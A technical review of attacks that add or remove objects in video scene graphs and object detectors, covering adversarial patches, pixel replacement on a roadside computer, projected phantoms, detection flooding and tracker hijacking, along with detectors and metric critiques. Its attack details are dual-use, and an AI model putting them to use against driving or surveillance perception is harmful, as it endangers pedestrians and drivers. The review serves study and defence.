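# Adding and removing objects in video scene graphs: the attacks and how they are detected

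## How a video becomes a scene graph, and what a structural attack changes

A scene graph describes a picture as a set of nodes, which are the objects, and directed edges, which are the relations between them. A relation written as subject, predicate and object, such as "pedestrian, on, crossing", is called a triplet. Researchers first built scene graphs for still images and later extended them to video, where the graph changes as objects enter, leave and interact. Other programs then use the graph alongside the pixels or instead of them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *Synthetic Visual Genome 2*, a dataset of 636,000 videos with automatically generated scene graphs. They list captioning, image retrieval and robot navigation among the uses of scene graphs. They also found that the language model GPT-4.1 answered questions about videos 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points more accurately when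 given their model's graphs.

A program that relies on the graph inherits its errors, including those an attacker causes. A structural attack makes the graph omit an object or relation that is in the scene, or include one that is not. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* that there is still little security research on scene graphs, and their own experiments use still images. Much of the evidence on adding and removing objects therefore comes from related work on object detection, tracking, augmented reality and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses.

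### From frames to nodes and edges

In the usual notation, the scene graph generator (the model that produces the graph) takes a video of T frames and outputs a sequence of graphs G_1, ..., G_T. In *DIFFVSGG*, Chen, Li and colleagues write the graph for frame t as G_t = (V_t, E_t), where V_t is the set of nodes and E_t the set of edges. Each node has a category and a location. Each edge has a direction, since "car behind cyclist" and "cyclist behind car" describe different scenes.

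Most systems first run an object detector, which finds the objects in a frame and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score. The second stage processes ordered pairs of objects, so five objects give twenty pairs. For each pair, DIFFVSGG combines the visual features of the subject, the features of the region that encloses both objects, and the position of the subject's box. A classifier then assigns a probability to every possible predicate.

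More than one predicate can hold for the same pair, since a person may be looking at a cup and holding it. Peddi, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unbiased and Robust Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Generation and Anticipation*, describe three rules for choosing which predicates enter the graph. A system can keep one predicate per pair in each category of relation, keep all of them, or keep several only where their confidence exceeds a threshold. Under the threshold rule, an edge can disappear when its score drops slightly, even if nothing visible in the scene has changed.

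The second stage can only relate objects that the first stage has found, so missed objects lead to missed relationships. On Action Genome, a standard dataset of people handling household objects, DIFFVSGG placed 71.9% of the annotated triplets among its ten highest-ranked predictions when it was given the true boxes and classes. When it had to find the objects itself, the figure fell to 32.8%.

Video adds a third task, deciding that the pedestrian in frame 12 is the pedestrian from frame 11. A track is the sequence of detections that the system treats as one object. Gao and colleagues build their tracks in two passes. In the first, a segmentation model outlines the objects and carries the outlines forward from frame to frame. The pipeline also checks for regions that no existing outline covers, and when such a region grows past a set size, it opens a new track with a new identity. A cautious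 matching rule is meant to keep two objects from swapping identities when one passes behind the other. The second pass runs through the video again, tracking each object from its first appearance. Gao and colleagues still report an average recall between 0.623 and 0.754 on three datasets, so many real objects end up without a matching track.

A node's meaning depends on whether the generator uses tracks. *TRKT* (2025), a paper on training generators with few labels, separates frame-level graphs, in which each node is one box in one frame, from tracklet-level graphs, in which each node is an object followed through the video. An attacker who suppresses a pedestrian in a single frame removes a node from that frame's graph, but the pedestrian's node in a tracklet-level graph may well remain because the track continues on either side of the gap.

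### Joining the frames

According to Chen, Li and colleagues, most of the leading systems work offline. They generate a graph for each frame independently and combine the graphs afterwards, which requires the whole video in advance and rules out live use. *Learning to Evolve Scenes* (2026) shows one way to combine them. Its pipeline samples five frames a second, extracts candidate triplets from each, ties them to regions of the image, and merges the frame graphs into one graph that contains every node and relation observed in the time window. It merges them because any single frame is incomplete, since objects hide one another and the captioning model leaves things out. Under that rule alone, the merged graph still contains an object deleted from one frame if it was observed in others, but it also keeps a false object inserted into just one frame.

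DIFFVSGG works online, processing frames in order and conditioning each new graph on the previous one. If a candidate object's similarity to every object in the past frame is below 0.2, the system treats it as new. It also stores positions and uses them to calculate how fast two objects approach each other. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026), a survey of graphs anchored in three-dimensional maps, describes a similar choice in robotics between a separate graph for every time step and one persistent graph whose attributes change. The persistent graph is compact and more common, but the system must match each observation to the right node, and a wrong match corrupts the graph's information about that object.

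Recent generators use vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. In *SceneGraphVLM*, Makarov, Gizetdinov and Yudin (2026) trained a small one to write the whole graph as structured text in about one second per frame, without a separate object detector or tracker. The model can receive the previous frame's graph in its prompt. They tested it on a video benchmark whose score averages the quality of objects and relations, with 1 being perfect. The model scored 0.688 when given the true previous graph, but 0.365 when given the one it had generated itself, which is the only kind available in practice.

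Some of that gap is an artefact, since neighbouring frames often have nearly identical graphs and a model given the true previous graph already has much of the answer. But part of it comes from errors carrying over, as Makarov and colleagues observe that when the previous graph is incomplete, the model tends to leave things out of the next one too. They measured ordinary mistakes, not attacks, though a deletion that succeeds once could plausibly persist in the same way. Unlike vision-language generators that drop the tracker, the model that Gao and colleagues trained on their dataset takes object tracks as input alongside the video.

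### Structural attacks, feature-level changes and plain errors

A street scene might contain five objects: a pedestrian, a crossing, a car, a traffic light and a cyclist. The pedestrian is on the crossing, in front of the car, and facing the traffic light. The car is stopped at the traffic light, and the cyclist is beside the car. The graph has five nodes, one for each object, and five edges, one for each relation.

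Deleting the pedestrian removes one node and three edges, while the other four nodes keep their classes, boxes and appearance. Relabelling the car as a bus leaves every node and edge in place and changes only the car's class, which is now wrong.

| Manipulation | Nodes | Edges | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | – |
| Delete the pedestrian | 4 | 2 | Structural (deletion) |
| Insert a second pedestrian on the crossing | 6 | 6 | Structural (insertion) |
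| Change "pedestrian in front of car" to "pedestrian behind car" | 5 | 5, one of them different | Structural (edge only) |
| Relabel the car as a bus | 5 | 5 | Feature-level |

This report follows Rotondi and colleagues in separating a graph's sets of nodes and edges from the functions that attach features to them. Features include the class label, the box, the colour and any embedding, a list of numbers that summarises an object's appearance or description. Let G_t, with node set V_t and edge set E_t, be the graph that a system produces from the untouched input, and let G'_t, with sets V'_t and E'_t, be the graph it produces under manipulation. The manipulation is a structural attack if V'_t differs from V_t or E'_t differs from E_t. A deletion attack removes a real object from the graph, and an insertion attack adds an object that is not in the scene. If both sets stay the same and only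 the features of some node differ, the manipulation is a feature-level change.

Here, two nodes count as the same object if they match in location and track, even if their labels differ. Otherwise, every relabelled car would count as one deletion plus one insertion. The predicate belongs to the edge, so replacing "in front of" with "behind" removes one triplet and adds another. Published benchmarks do not always separate relabelling from structural changes in this way. SceneGraphVLM's evaluation accepts a predicted relation only if the predicate and both class labels match, so if a car were relabelled as a bus, none of its relations would count as correct. A fall in a benchmark score therefore does not show whether relabelling or a structural change caused it.

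Peddi and colleagues define the graph as only its set of triplets. Under that definition, removing the pedestrian from the street graph would also remove the crossing, because the crossing has no other relation. The pair (V_t, E_t) keeps the crossing as an isolated node.

*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "structural attack" in a similar way for augmented reality, where a headset overlays virtual content on the real view. It uses a vision-language model to turn each frame into a graph and considers four manipulations: altered text, altered appearance or position, removed objects and added objects. It calls the removals and additions structural, as distinct from the text and visual changes, which show up as anomalies in the embeddings. The definition above is slightly wider because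 it also covers edges. For example, one of the paper's visual modifications moves a stop sign to the middle of a junction. If this changes the sign's relations to the road, the definition above also counts it as a structural attack.

Assuming that the other four nodes keep their features is a simplification. DIFFVSGG determines an object's final class and box from all the pairs in which that object is the subject, so removing the pedestrian could slightly shift the car's scores. A generator that describes each object using only that object's pixels would not have this side effect.

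An ordinary detection error can produce exactly the same graph as an attack. A pedestrian may be missing because someone removed her or because a van hid her. An error is measured as the gap between the graph and the real scene on untouched input, while an attack's effect is the gap between the graphs with and without the manipulation. On clean video, SceneGraphVLM's object recall with its own previous graph was 0.469, so it missed, misnamed or misplaced more than half of the annotated objects. Gao and colleagues had people check a sample of their automatic annotations, and 85.4% of the relations were correct, with most of the mistakes in crowded scenes or behind obstructions. Peddi and colleagues corrupt test frames on purpose to imitate the lighting and other disturbances that affect deployed cameras. An attack detector, which decides whether someone has manipulated a system's input or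 output, has to tolerate all these errors and disturbances because none of them involves an adversary.

### Where an attacker can act, and what the attacker knows

The first place an attacker can interfere is the physical scene, by putting something in front of the camera, such as a printed pattern or camouflage. This requires no access to the computer behind the camera. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, note that when an attack only confuses the model, the target usually remains in plain view, so a person or a different sensor may still notice it.

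An attacker with access to the video stream can avoid that weakness, at least within the camera feed. Hasan and colleagues assume an intruder on a roadside computer who alters frames before they reach the object detector, replacing each target with earlier footage of the same patch of background. At an intersection in South Carolina, this cut detections by up to 97.59%. The test measured only an object detector, but a scene graph built from its detections would have no node for a pedestrian it missed. A human operator watching the altered feed would also see an empty crossing, but a LiDAR unit or a second camera on another connection would not share the error.

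Chang and colleagues show that an attacker who controls the model's training can also make a generator change chosen relations in response to a trigger patch, while object classes and boxes stay the same. Finally, an attacker with write access could directly edit a stored graph, such as one that a robot keeps for weeks. Every camera frame would still be authentic, so a check that examines only images would miss the edit.

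Attackers differ in knowledge as well as access. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. A black-box attacker knows neither and can at most submit inputs and observe results. Many attackers fall in between. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) considers someone who edits a video so that a moderation model overlooks a harmful segment. This attacker generally knows how many frames the model samples but nothing about its internals, and some versions of the attack do not need even the frame count. The intruder in the roadside experiment uses his own object detector to locate targets and does not need to know which detector the victim uses.

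An adaptive attacker knows the attack detector and designs the attack to evade it. Knowing the detector doesn't require knowing the perception model, so an attacker can be both adaptive and black-box. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so a published detection rate measured against attackers who ignore the detector is an upper limit on the rate against adaptive ones.

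### True and false positive rates

An attack detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate.

*Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (2025) describes a system that measures how far a frame's graph lies from reference graphs. On normal frames this distance averaged 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.11. The system flags a frame when its distance is more than two standard deviations above that average, or above 0.54. If we assume that distances on normal frames follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of those frames exceed the limit, which is roughly 41 false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second. Raising the limit to three standard deviations above the average, or 0.65,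 would reduce the false alarms to two or three a minute, but the system would then miss any attack that produces a distance between 0.54 and 0.65.

When attacks are rare, a larger share of alarms are false. If 10 frames in 10,000 contain an attack, an attack detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2.3% will flag nine or ten attacked frames and about 230 clean ones, so around 96% of its alarms will be false.

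A false positive rate per frame is also not comparable to one per clip. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a rate of 2.3% per frame would put at least one false alarm in almost every ten-second clip. But neighbouring frames resemble one another, so false alarms cluster and fewer clips would contain one.

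## Making an object disappear

A deletion attack removes a real object from the scene graph, but an object can also drop out because something hides it, it leaves the view, or the object detector misses it.

A deletion attack removes an object that the graph would otherwise have included. The pedestrian on the crossing can also be missing from the graph when nobody has tampered with the video. A van may stop between her and the camera and occlude her, so she is still in the scene but out of sight. She may reach the pavement and leave the view. Or the object detector may miss her in plain sight, scoring her at 0.45 against a threshold of 0.5, perhaps because the light is poor.

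A system under attack produces only the manipulated graph, so its operator can't make this comparison and has to judge from the circumstances. An occluded pedestrian usually disappears behind something and reappears on the other side, and one who leaves usually does so at the edge of the picture. A pedestrian who vanishes for good in the middle of an empty crossing is harder to explain. But if the deletion starts before she enters the view, she never appears in the graph, so there is no sudden disappearance to notice.

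A missed detection also has to last before it affects a system that uses tracks. Jia, Lu and colleagues studied this for self-driving cars in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019). With commonly recommended settings at 30 frames a second, a track ends only after 60 frames without a matching detection, and a new one starts only after the object is detected in six consecutive frames. They concluded that an attack that only hides the object must succeed on more than 98% of frames to erase an existing track, and that no attack known in 2019 was that reliable. Even 98% may not be enough, because if successes were independent from frame to frame, the chance of 60 in a row would be about 30%.

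The same two settings help an attacker who hides the pedestrian from the start. If the object detector finds her only in an occasional frame, the tracker does not create a track, because it needs detections in six consecutive frames.

### Pushing the confidence score below the threshold

One way to delete an object is to leave it in the picture and lower the object detector's confidence in it. Printed patches that hide their wearer from a detector work this way, as do small digital changes to the pixels. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) describes a digital attack that computes a single pattern for a whole clip and adds it to every frame. The attack is "universal" in that the pattern does not depend on the frame. It is white-box and targets Mask R-CNN, an object detector that also outlines each object.

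Earlier attacks often computed separate noise for each frame, so the noise flickered. Jacob and colleagues also found that penalizing the sum of absolute pixel changes, a common way to keep a pattern sparse, produced noise that trailed behind moving objects. They penalized the nuclear norm instead.

To see what this penalty does, treat one colour channel of the pattern as a matrix δ with a number for every pixel. Any such matrix is a sum of simple layers, where each layer is one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers, with a weight σ_i that is zero or positive. These weights are the singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum:

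‖δ‖_* = σ_1 + σ_2 + ... + σ_r

Suppose one pattern has a single layer of weight 10 and another has 100 layers of weight 1. The squared weights add up to 100 in both, so the patterns have the same overall energy, but their nuclear norms are 10 and 100. The penalty therefore pushes the optimisation towards a few broad layers and away from scattered speckle. In the experiments, the resulting patterns lay mainly in the background. A second, ordinary penalty limits the total size of the change.

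Jacob and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the number of boxes in the attacked video by the number in the clean video. The ratio was 0.06 on PETS 2009, a set of surveillance recordings of people walking, and 0.19 on webcam footage of a crossroads in Coldwater, Michigan. The best competing method had ratios of 0.63 and 0.34, respectively, with a larger nuclear norm in both cases. A stricter version of the attack, which built a smoother pattern from only the largest singular value, removed considerably fewer boxes, with ratios of 0.45 and 0.42.

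The box ratio counts false boxes as well as real ones, so 0.19 does not necessarily mean that 19% of the people were still detected. An attack that removed every real box and created a few false ones would also have a ratio above zero. The ratio also does not measure how long any one person stayed undetected, which matters for erasing a track. Jacob and colleagues leave tracking and defences to future work, and their method assumes a static camera. They computed the pattern from the frames of the clip they were attacking. A live attacker would need a pattern that works on frames the camera has not yet recorded, which is probably harder.

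The pedestrian remains visible, and a different object detector might still find her, because the pattern exploits the weaknesses of one model.

### Replacing the object's pixels

The other way to delete an object is to paint it out, which leaves nothing in the frame for any model to detect. In the experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the intruder on the roadside computer does this. The attack software covers each pedestrian with a patch from the most recent frame in which no pedestrian stood on that spot, then blends the patch's edges into the current frame.

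Hasan and colleagues took one frame every two seconds from 28 daytime videos of the South Carolina intersection, 191 frames in all. They ran the attack at two resolutions and with two object detectors: YOLO26, a recent fast model, and Faster R-CNN, an older one that works in two stages. They tried to remove only pedestrians, and counted a frame as a success if the detector found no pedestrian in it afterwards.

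| Object detector | Frame size | Reduction in detections | Successful frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO26 | 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | both | about 87% | 70.55% to 74.69% |

The success rate is lower than the reduction in detections because a frame counts as a failure if even one pedestrian remains. At the higher resolution, YOLO26 detected more pedestrians, and for some of them no earlier view showed the spot empty. The figures for Faster R-CNN are lower partly because it often detected pedestrians where there were none. The attack replaced that background with more of the same background, and the model detected pedestrians there again.

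Hasan and colleagues excluded frames in which the object detector had found nobody before the attack, and frames for which no clean earlier view existed. These exclusions probably make the attack look more successful than it is. The first is unavoidable, but the second leaves out cases where the attack could not work, such as a person who has been standing in one place since the recording began. Both YOLO26 percentages are consistent with a total of 163 frames, with 154 and 145 successes, which would mean that 28 of the 191 frames were excluded. If the attack had failed on all 28, its best success rate would fall from 94% to 81%. The true rate is somewhere between the two, since some of those frames may have had no pedestrian in them.

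The same model also appears to have both located the pedestrians and checked whether they were gone. If it missed a pedestrian in the original frame, she stayed in the picture, but the model would probably miss her again, so she seldom counted against the attack. A victim with a better object detector than the attacker's would find her.

The success rate was measured on frames two seconds apart, so it can't show whether the pedestrian stayed hidden in between. It also can't show whether her track would have ended, because the tracker settings discussed by Jia and colleagues keep a lost object's track for 60 frames, which is exactly two seconds.

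Neither Hasan and colleagues nor Jacob and colleagues ran a scene graph generator. A generator that reads the image directly, like SceneGraphVLM, has no separate object detector to attack, so a pattern computed against Mask R-CNN might have little effect on it. Painting the pedestrian out should still work, because the generator would never receive her pixels.

### What the similarity scores measure

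Hasan and colleagues report that the altered frames closely resemble the originals. They use two standard measures. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels, MSE:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and higher values mean smaller differences between images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Over whole frames, PSNR was above 40 dB and SSIM above 0.996 in every configuration. Inside the replaced boxes, with YOLO26, PSNR was about 15.6 dB and SSIM was between 0.50 and 0.55.

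The low scores inside the boxes are expected, since they compare a pedestrian with an empty road. The 40 dB score for whole frames mostly reflects how small the pedestrians were, so it is weak evidence that the replacement looked convincing. A gap of about 24.6 dB means that the average squared error inside the boxes was nearly 290 times that of the whole frame. If all the changes were inside the boxes, the boxes covered about a third of one percent of the frame, or roughly 40 by 80 pixels in a 1280 by 720 frame. Doubling the squared error inside them would lower the whole-frame score by only 3 dB.

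A better test would compare the result with the same scene filmed without the pedestrian. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, recorded such pairs by filming a scene from a tripod, removing the object and filming again within two minutes. They also tested common measures of stability over time by taking good object removals and dropping frames or swapping in frames from elsewhere in the video. The scores of two widely used whole-frame measures barely changed, and even tended to improve. The unchanged background dominates such measures. Their own measure compares only the restored region in one frame with the same region in the next. It was designed to measure editing quality, and nobody has yet evaluated it as an attack detector, but a detector that averages over the whole frame would presumably miss the same errors.

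### Speed, shadows and moving cameras

The whole process took between 0.074 and 0.172 seconds per frame on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Hasan and colleagues cite a limit of 0.1 seconds for safety messages between vehicles and roadside equipment, and call anything from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds "near real time". If the attack processed frames one at a time, it could handle about 6 to 14 per second. Video from a 30-frame-per-second camera would therefore lag or lose frames, which an operator might notice. A roadside computer is also unlikely to contain an A100. An intruder could send the video elsewhere for processing, but that would add delay.

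Reusing earlier footage requires a nearly still camera, since the same pixel coordinates must show the same piece of road, and the camera must have recorded that piece of road empty. *Recoverability-Aware Evaluation of Diffusion Video Inpainting and Object Removal* (Qi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates the background pixels hidden by an object into those visible in some other frame, which an attacker can copy, and those visible in no other frame, which the attacker has to invent. Nearly everything behind a pedestrian who keeps walking becomes visible at some point, while the road behind a parked car may stay hidden for the whole video.

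Copied background can also be out of date. In the South Carolina test, the search for a clean view checked only for pedestrians, so a patch could in principle contain part of a car that has since driven off, and the deletion would then insert that part into the scene. The attack also replaces only a box around the person and a narrow border, so a long shadow would remain on the crossing. *EffectErase* (2026) compares several dedicated editing tools and finds that general video inpainting, which fills a marked region with invented content, fails to erase effects outside that region, while specialised removal tools still leave traces of shadows and reflections.

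Hasan and colleagues chose copying because they considered inpainting too slow for live video, but it may now be fast enough. In *StreamErase*, Dong, Tu and colleagues (2026) present a model that erases objects from streaming video at 26 frames a second on one H200 graphics processor, at a resolution of 832 by 480. They trained it to remove shadows and reflections along with the object, and it does not need a still camera. It delays the picture by 0.87 seconds, which is far beyond the limit for vehicle safety messages, although an operator watching a surveillance feed might not notice. They built it as an editing tool and did not test it against an object detector or an attack detector. Still, the need for a fixed camera seems to be a limit of copying earlier footage, so moving cameras may not stay protected from object removal for long.

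### Looking for traces of the removal

If an attack removes the pedestrian's pixels, a detector has to find signs of the editing. Hasan and colleagues tried three publicly available models designed to find manipulated regions in still images, without retraining them. Each model scored every frame, and the researchers checked whether altered frames scored higher than originals.

| Model | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | F1 score |
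|---|---|---|---|
| DeCLIP | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.56 | about 0.67 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.67 |
| MVSS-Net plus | about 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.49 | about 0.6 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered frame scores higher than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is chance. All three models scored close to or below 0.5. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged frames that are altered with the share of altered frames that are flagged, overstates their performance, because a model that flags every frame gets 0.67 when half the frames are altered. DeCLIP and PSCC-Net flagged almost every frame, so their true and false positive rates were both high.

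*A PatchMatch-based Dense-field Algorithm for Video Copy-Move Detection and Localization* (2017) offers a likely explanation. Background copied over an object has the same statistics as the background around it and lacks the distinctive points that help a program recognise a duplicate. The roadside attack is also harder to detect with methods that look for a camera's fixed noise pattern. It copies each patch from the same position in the same camera's image, so the patch should carry the right pattern.

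The removal may still be detectable. The three models examined one frame at a time, and Hasan and colleagues tested no attack detector that compares frames. They suggest developing checks for consistency over time and between sensors, and think models trained on this kind of manipulation may do better.

Older work gives some support for that. *Video Inpainting Localization with Contrastive Learning* (2024) trained a model on videos altered by two inpainting programs and tested it on a third. The region the model marked overlapped the altered region by 0.76, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (Tayfor, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2021 method that uses the differences left after accounting for motion between frames. It recognised 85% of frames with a forged object and 99.3% of authentic frames, but the figure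 for forged frames fell to 81% when the video was more heavily compressed. Neither method has been tested on the roadside attack, and both predate the streaming erasers of 2026.

Suitable test data are scarce. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) describes benchmarks for locally altered images as much less mature than those for entirely synthetic ones. For video, Umur, Güşlü and Delibasoglu (2026), in *Detecting Temporally Localized Manipulations in Authentic Video Streams*, found that existing datasets do not adequately cover short altered stretches in otherwise authentic recordings. Removing a pedestrian from a video for the ten seconds she needs to cross the road would be this kind of alteration.

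A detector can use evidence from outside the video, so it doesn't have to find traces of editing in the picture. A person who moves through a room disturbs the Wi-Fi signals there, whether or not the video shows her. *Towards Cross-Modal Forgery Detection and Localization on Live Surveillance Videos* (2021) introduced Secure-Pose, which compares the body positions visible to a camera with those inferred from Wi-Fi. According to Tayfor and colleagues, its tests included replacing people with empty background, much as the roadside attack does. Secure-Pose detected forgeries with 95.1% accuracy, and Tayfor and colleagues report 98.7% for an extended version. The original test used one camera and two Wi-Fi receivers, so Secure-Pose's accuracy at a busy intersection is unknown.

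A camera can also sign its frames cryptographically, which reveals any later change to the pixels, however plausible it looks. Tayfor and colleagues note that this needs suitable hardware at the moment of recording. The camera itself would have to sign the frames to expose the intruder at the roadside, because a signature added on the compromised computer would certify the altered frames. Signing would not detect a printed patch, which is already in the scene when the camera records it.

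## Making an object appear, and moving a track off its object

An insertion attack makes the scene graph include an object that is not in the scene, such as a second pedestrian on the crossing. A program that uses only the graph cannot distinguish this false pedestrian from a real one.

New nodes also appear when there is no attack. A real pedestrian usually enters at the edge of the picture, steps out from behind a van, or starts as a small distant figure and grows, while a false one may appear at full size in the middle of the road. The way an object enters is a useful clue but not proof, since a false road sign printed on the side of a bus enters the view with the bus.

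Misclassifying a litter bin as a pedestrian is a feature-level change if the graph would otherwise have contained the bin. The distinction between feature-level changes and insertions is less clear for things the object detector normally ignores. For example, if the detector has no class for billboards but reports the person pictured on one as a pedestrian, the graph gains a node, so this counts as an insertion.

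### Patterns, images and false sensor returns

One way to insert an object is to compute a pattern that the object detector mistakes for one. *DPatch* (2018) describes a patch of, for example, 40 by 40 pixels. Its targeted form makes the detector report the patch as an object and ignore everything else in the image. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that the DPatch experiments did not verify that the patch works in the physical world. It also describes work by Eykholt and colleagues that aimed either to make a detector "create" an object or to make one disappear. Computing such patterns usually requires access to the target model or a similar one.

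An attacker needs no such access to show the object detector a picture of a pedestrian, because the detector is supposed to recognise things that look like pedestrians. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested this on two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. They use "phantom" for a flat image, projected or shown on a screen, that such a system detects as a real object. The Tesla braked for a pedestrian projected onto the road, and the Mobileye issued a false notification for a projected road sign. The Tesla also stopped in the middle of the road when a stop sign appeared briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard. An earlier paper, also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, reports that phantoms could make a car steer into the oncoming lane, and suggests projecting them from a drone.

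Accounts differ on how long the image has to be visible. On their project page, Nassi and colleagues give 0.125 seconds for the stop sign that stopped the Tesla. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), a news item, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. The longer figure is for tricking the Tesla "reliably", which may explain the difference.

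Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software, as a precaution, treated objects as real even when its radar and ultrasonic sensors did not detect them. They also built GhostBusters, an attack detector that uses only the camera. It combines four small neural networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, it had a true positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. All these results concern hardware and software from 2020, so they are weak evidence about how current cars would react.

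Later work varies how the image reaches the camera. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), the attacker breaks into a computer network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it is printed, so nobody has to visit the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane lines onto the road for eight seconds. The projected lines would be false nodes in a graph that includes lane markings.

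*PHANTOM* (2025) uses perspective illusions, which look right only from a particular position. In the driving simulator CARLA, the illusions succeeded every time in sunny and cloudy conditions once the car was 7 to 8 metres away, and 50% to 100% of the time in the evening and at night at 4 to 7 metres. These may not be success rates for adding objects, because an illusion can also disguise an object. The illusions, optimised on one object detector, also worked on four others. At 50 miles per hour, a car covers 8 metres in about 0.36 seconds, which is too little time to stop.

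In augmented reality, an attacker who controls the software that draws the overlay can place a virtual object in the view. An intruder in a video stream could paste in a pedestrian, the reverse of the pixel replacement at the South Carolina intersection. LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so an attacker with equipment that sends well-timed pulses to the sensor can create points where nothing stands. The resulting object still has to move plausibly.

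### Flooding the system with false objects

Some attacks insert as many objects as possible. *Overload* (2023) distinguishes an "appearing attack", which creates a specific object to provoke a wrong decision, from a latency attack, which creates so many objects that the system can't process them in time.

The usual target is non-maximum suppression. Many object detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and this step keeps the highest-scoring box and discards those that overlap it heavily. It takes longer when there are more boxes. In *Phantom Sponges* (2022), Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues computed a single pattern that adds phantom objects to any frame while preserving the real detections so that the attack stays unnoticed for longer. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a later attack called Groundswell raised the number of candidate boxes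 in one detector from 101 to about 19,000.

Suppression would remove most of those candidates before they became nodes. Daedalus gets around this by shrinking the false boxes until they no longer overlap enough to be discarded. According to the same survey, the attack works from printed posters.

Newer object detectors such as YOLO26, one of the two models in the South Carolina test, have no suppression step. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) showed that flooding still works on them, but the delay occurs in the tracker instead. They computed one pattern for each of three detectors, using full knowledge of the model and changing no colour value by more than 8 levels out of 255. They added each pattern to 593 frames of driving video that they had not used to compute it.

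| Object detector | Detections per frame, clean → attacked | Active tracks, clean → attacked | Tracker time |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-n | 6.0 → 9.1 | 2.5 → 6.1 | 1.25 times as long |
| YOLOv10-n | 5.9 → 14.2 | 2.3 → 9.1 | 1.59 times as long |
| RT-DETR-l | 22.8 → 65.4 | 7.8 → 28.8 | 2.22 times as long |

Gu and colleagues were interested in delay, which was modest at this strength. The number of tracks matters more for a scene graph, because a generator that considers every ordered pair of objects has to classify 56 pairs with 8 tracks and 812 with 29.

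Gu and colleagues did not compare the boxes with the true objects, so some of the extra boxes may mark real objects that the model had previously missed. The effect depends heavily on the pattern. A second pattern for RT-DETR, computed at the same strength, produced 36.8 detections per frame instead of 65.4.

The paper's defence is to cap the number of detections that reach the tracker. With a cap of 10, RT-DETR's total processing time was almost back to normal, but on clean video the cap let through only 42% of the detections. The defence was tested only against attackers who did not know about it. The paper acknowledges that an adaptive attacker could give the false objects higher confidence scores than the real ones. The cap would then throw out the real objects, turning an insertion attack into a deletion attack.

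### How a track begins and ends

False detections in a few frames don't always produce a false track, but when they do, the track can last much longer than the detections. Both effects come from how trackers handle the ordinary mistakes of object detectors.

In the common design, the tracker estimates each object's position and velocity and uses them to predict where the object will be in the next frame, usually with a Kalman filter. It then matches predictions to new detections, often by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A matched detection updates the track's position and velocity, which a Kalman filter does by taking a weighted combination of the prediction and the detection.

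The tracker starts a track after a set number of detections in a row and ends it after a set number of missed frames. Jia and colleagues call these settings the hit count H and the reserved age R. The recommended values are 0.2 and 2 times the frame rate, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. H filters out brief false detections, and R keeps a pedestrian's track from ending while she passes behind a van.

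If a false object appears in b consecutive frames, where b is at least H, its track lasts for roughly b − H + R frames. With the recommended settings, false detections in 6 frames (0.2 seconds) therefore produce a 60-frame (2-second) track. Jia and colleagues note that real systems tend to use smaller values. With H = 2 and R = 5, which they also tested, false detections in two frames would produce a track of only about five frames. Whether the false node stays in the scene graph for that long also depends on whether the generator includes tracks that have no detection in the current frame.

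The recommended settings make a lasting insertion much easier than a lasting deletion. At 30 frames a second, the 125 milliseconds in the Tesla result is about four frames, too few for a tracker that requires six. If that four-frame estimate is right, the car probably confirmed stop signs faster than the recommended setting allows.

### Tracker hijacking

An attacker can also take over an existing track, which Jia and colleagues (ICLR 2020) called tracker hijacking. In the attacked frame, the detector misses the real object and reports a false box of similar shape slightly to one side. The false box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track, which shifts the track's estimated motion in that direction. When the detector finds the real object again, the track's predicted position may be too far away for a match. The old track then continues without its object, and the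 object gets a new track only after H frames.

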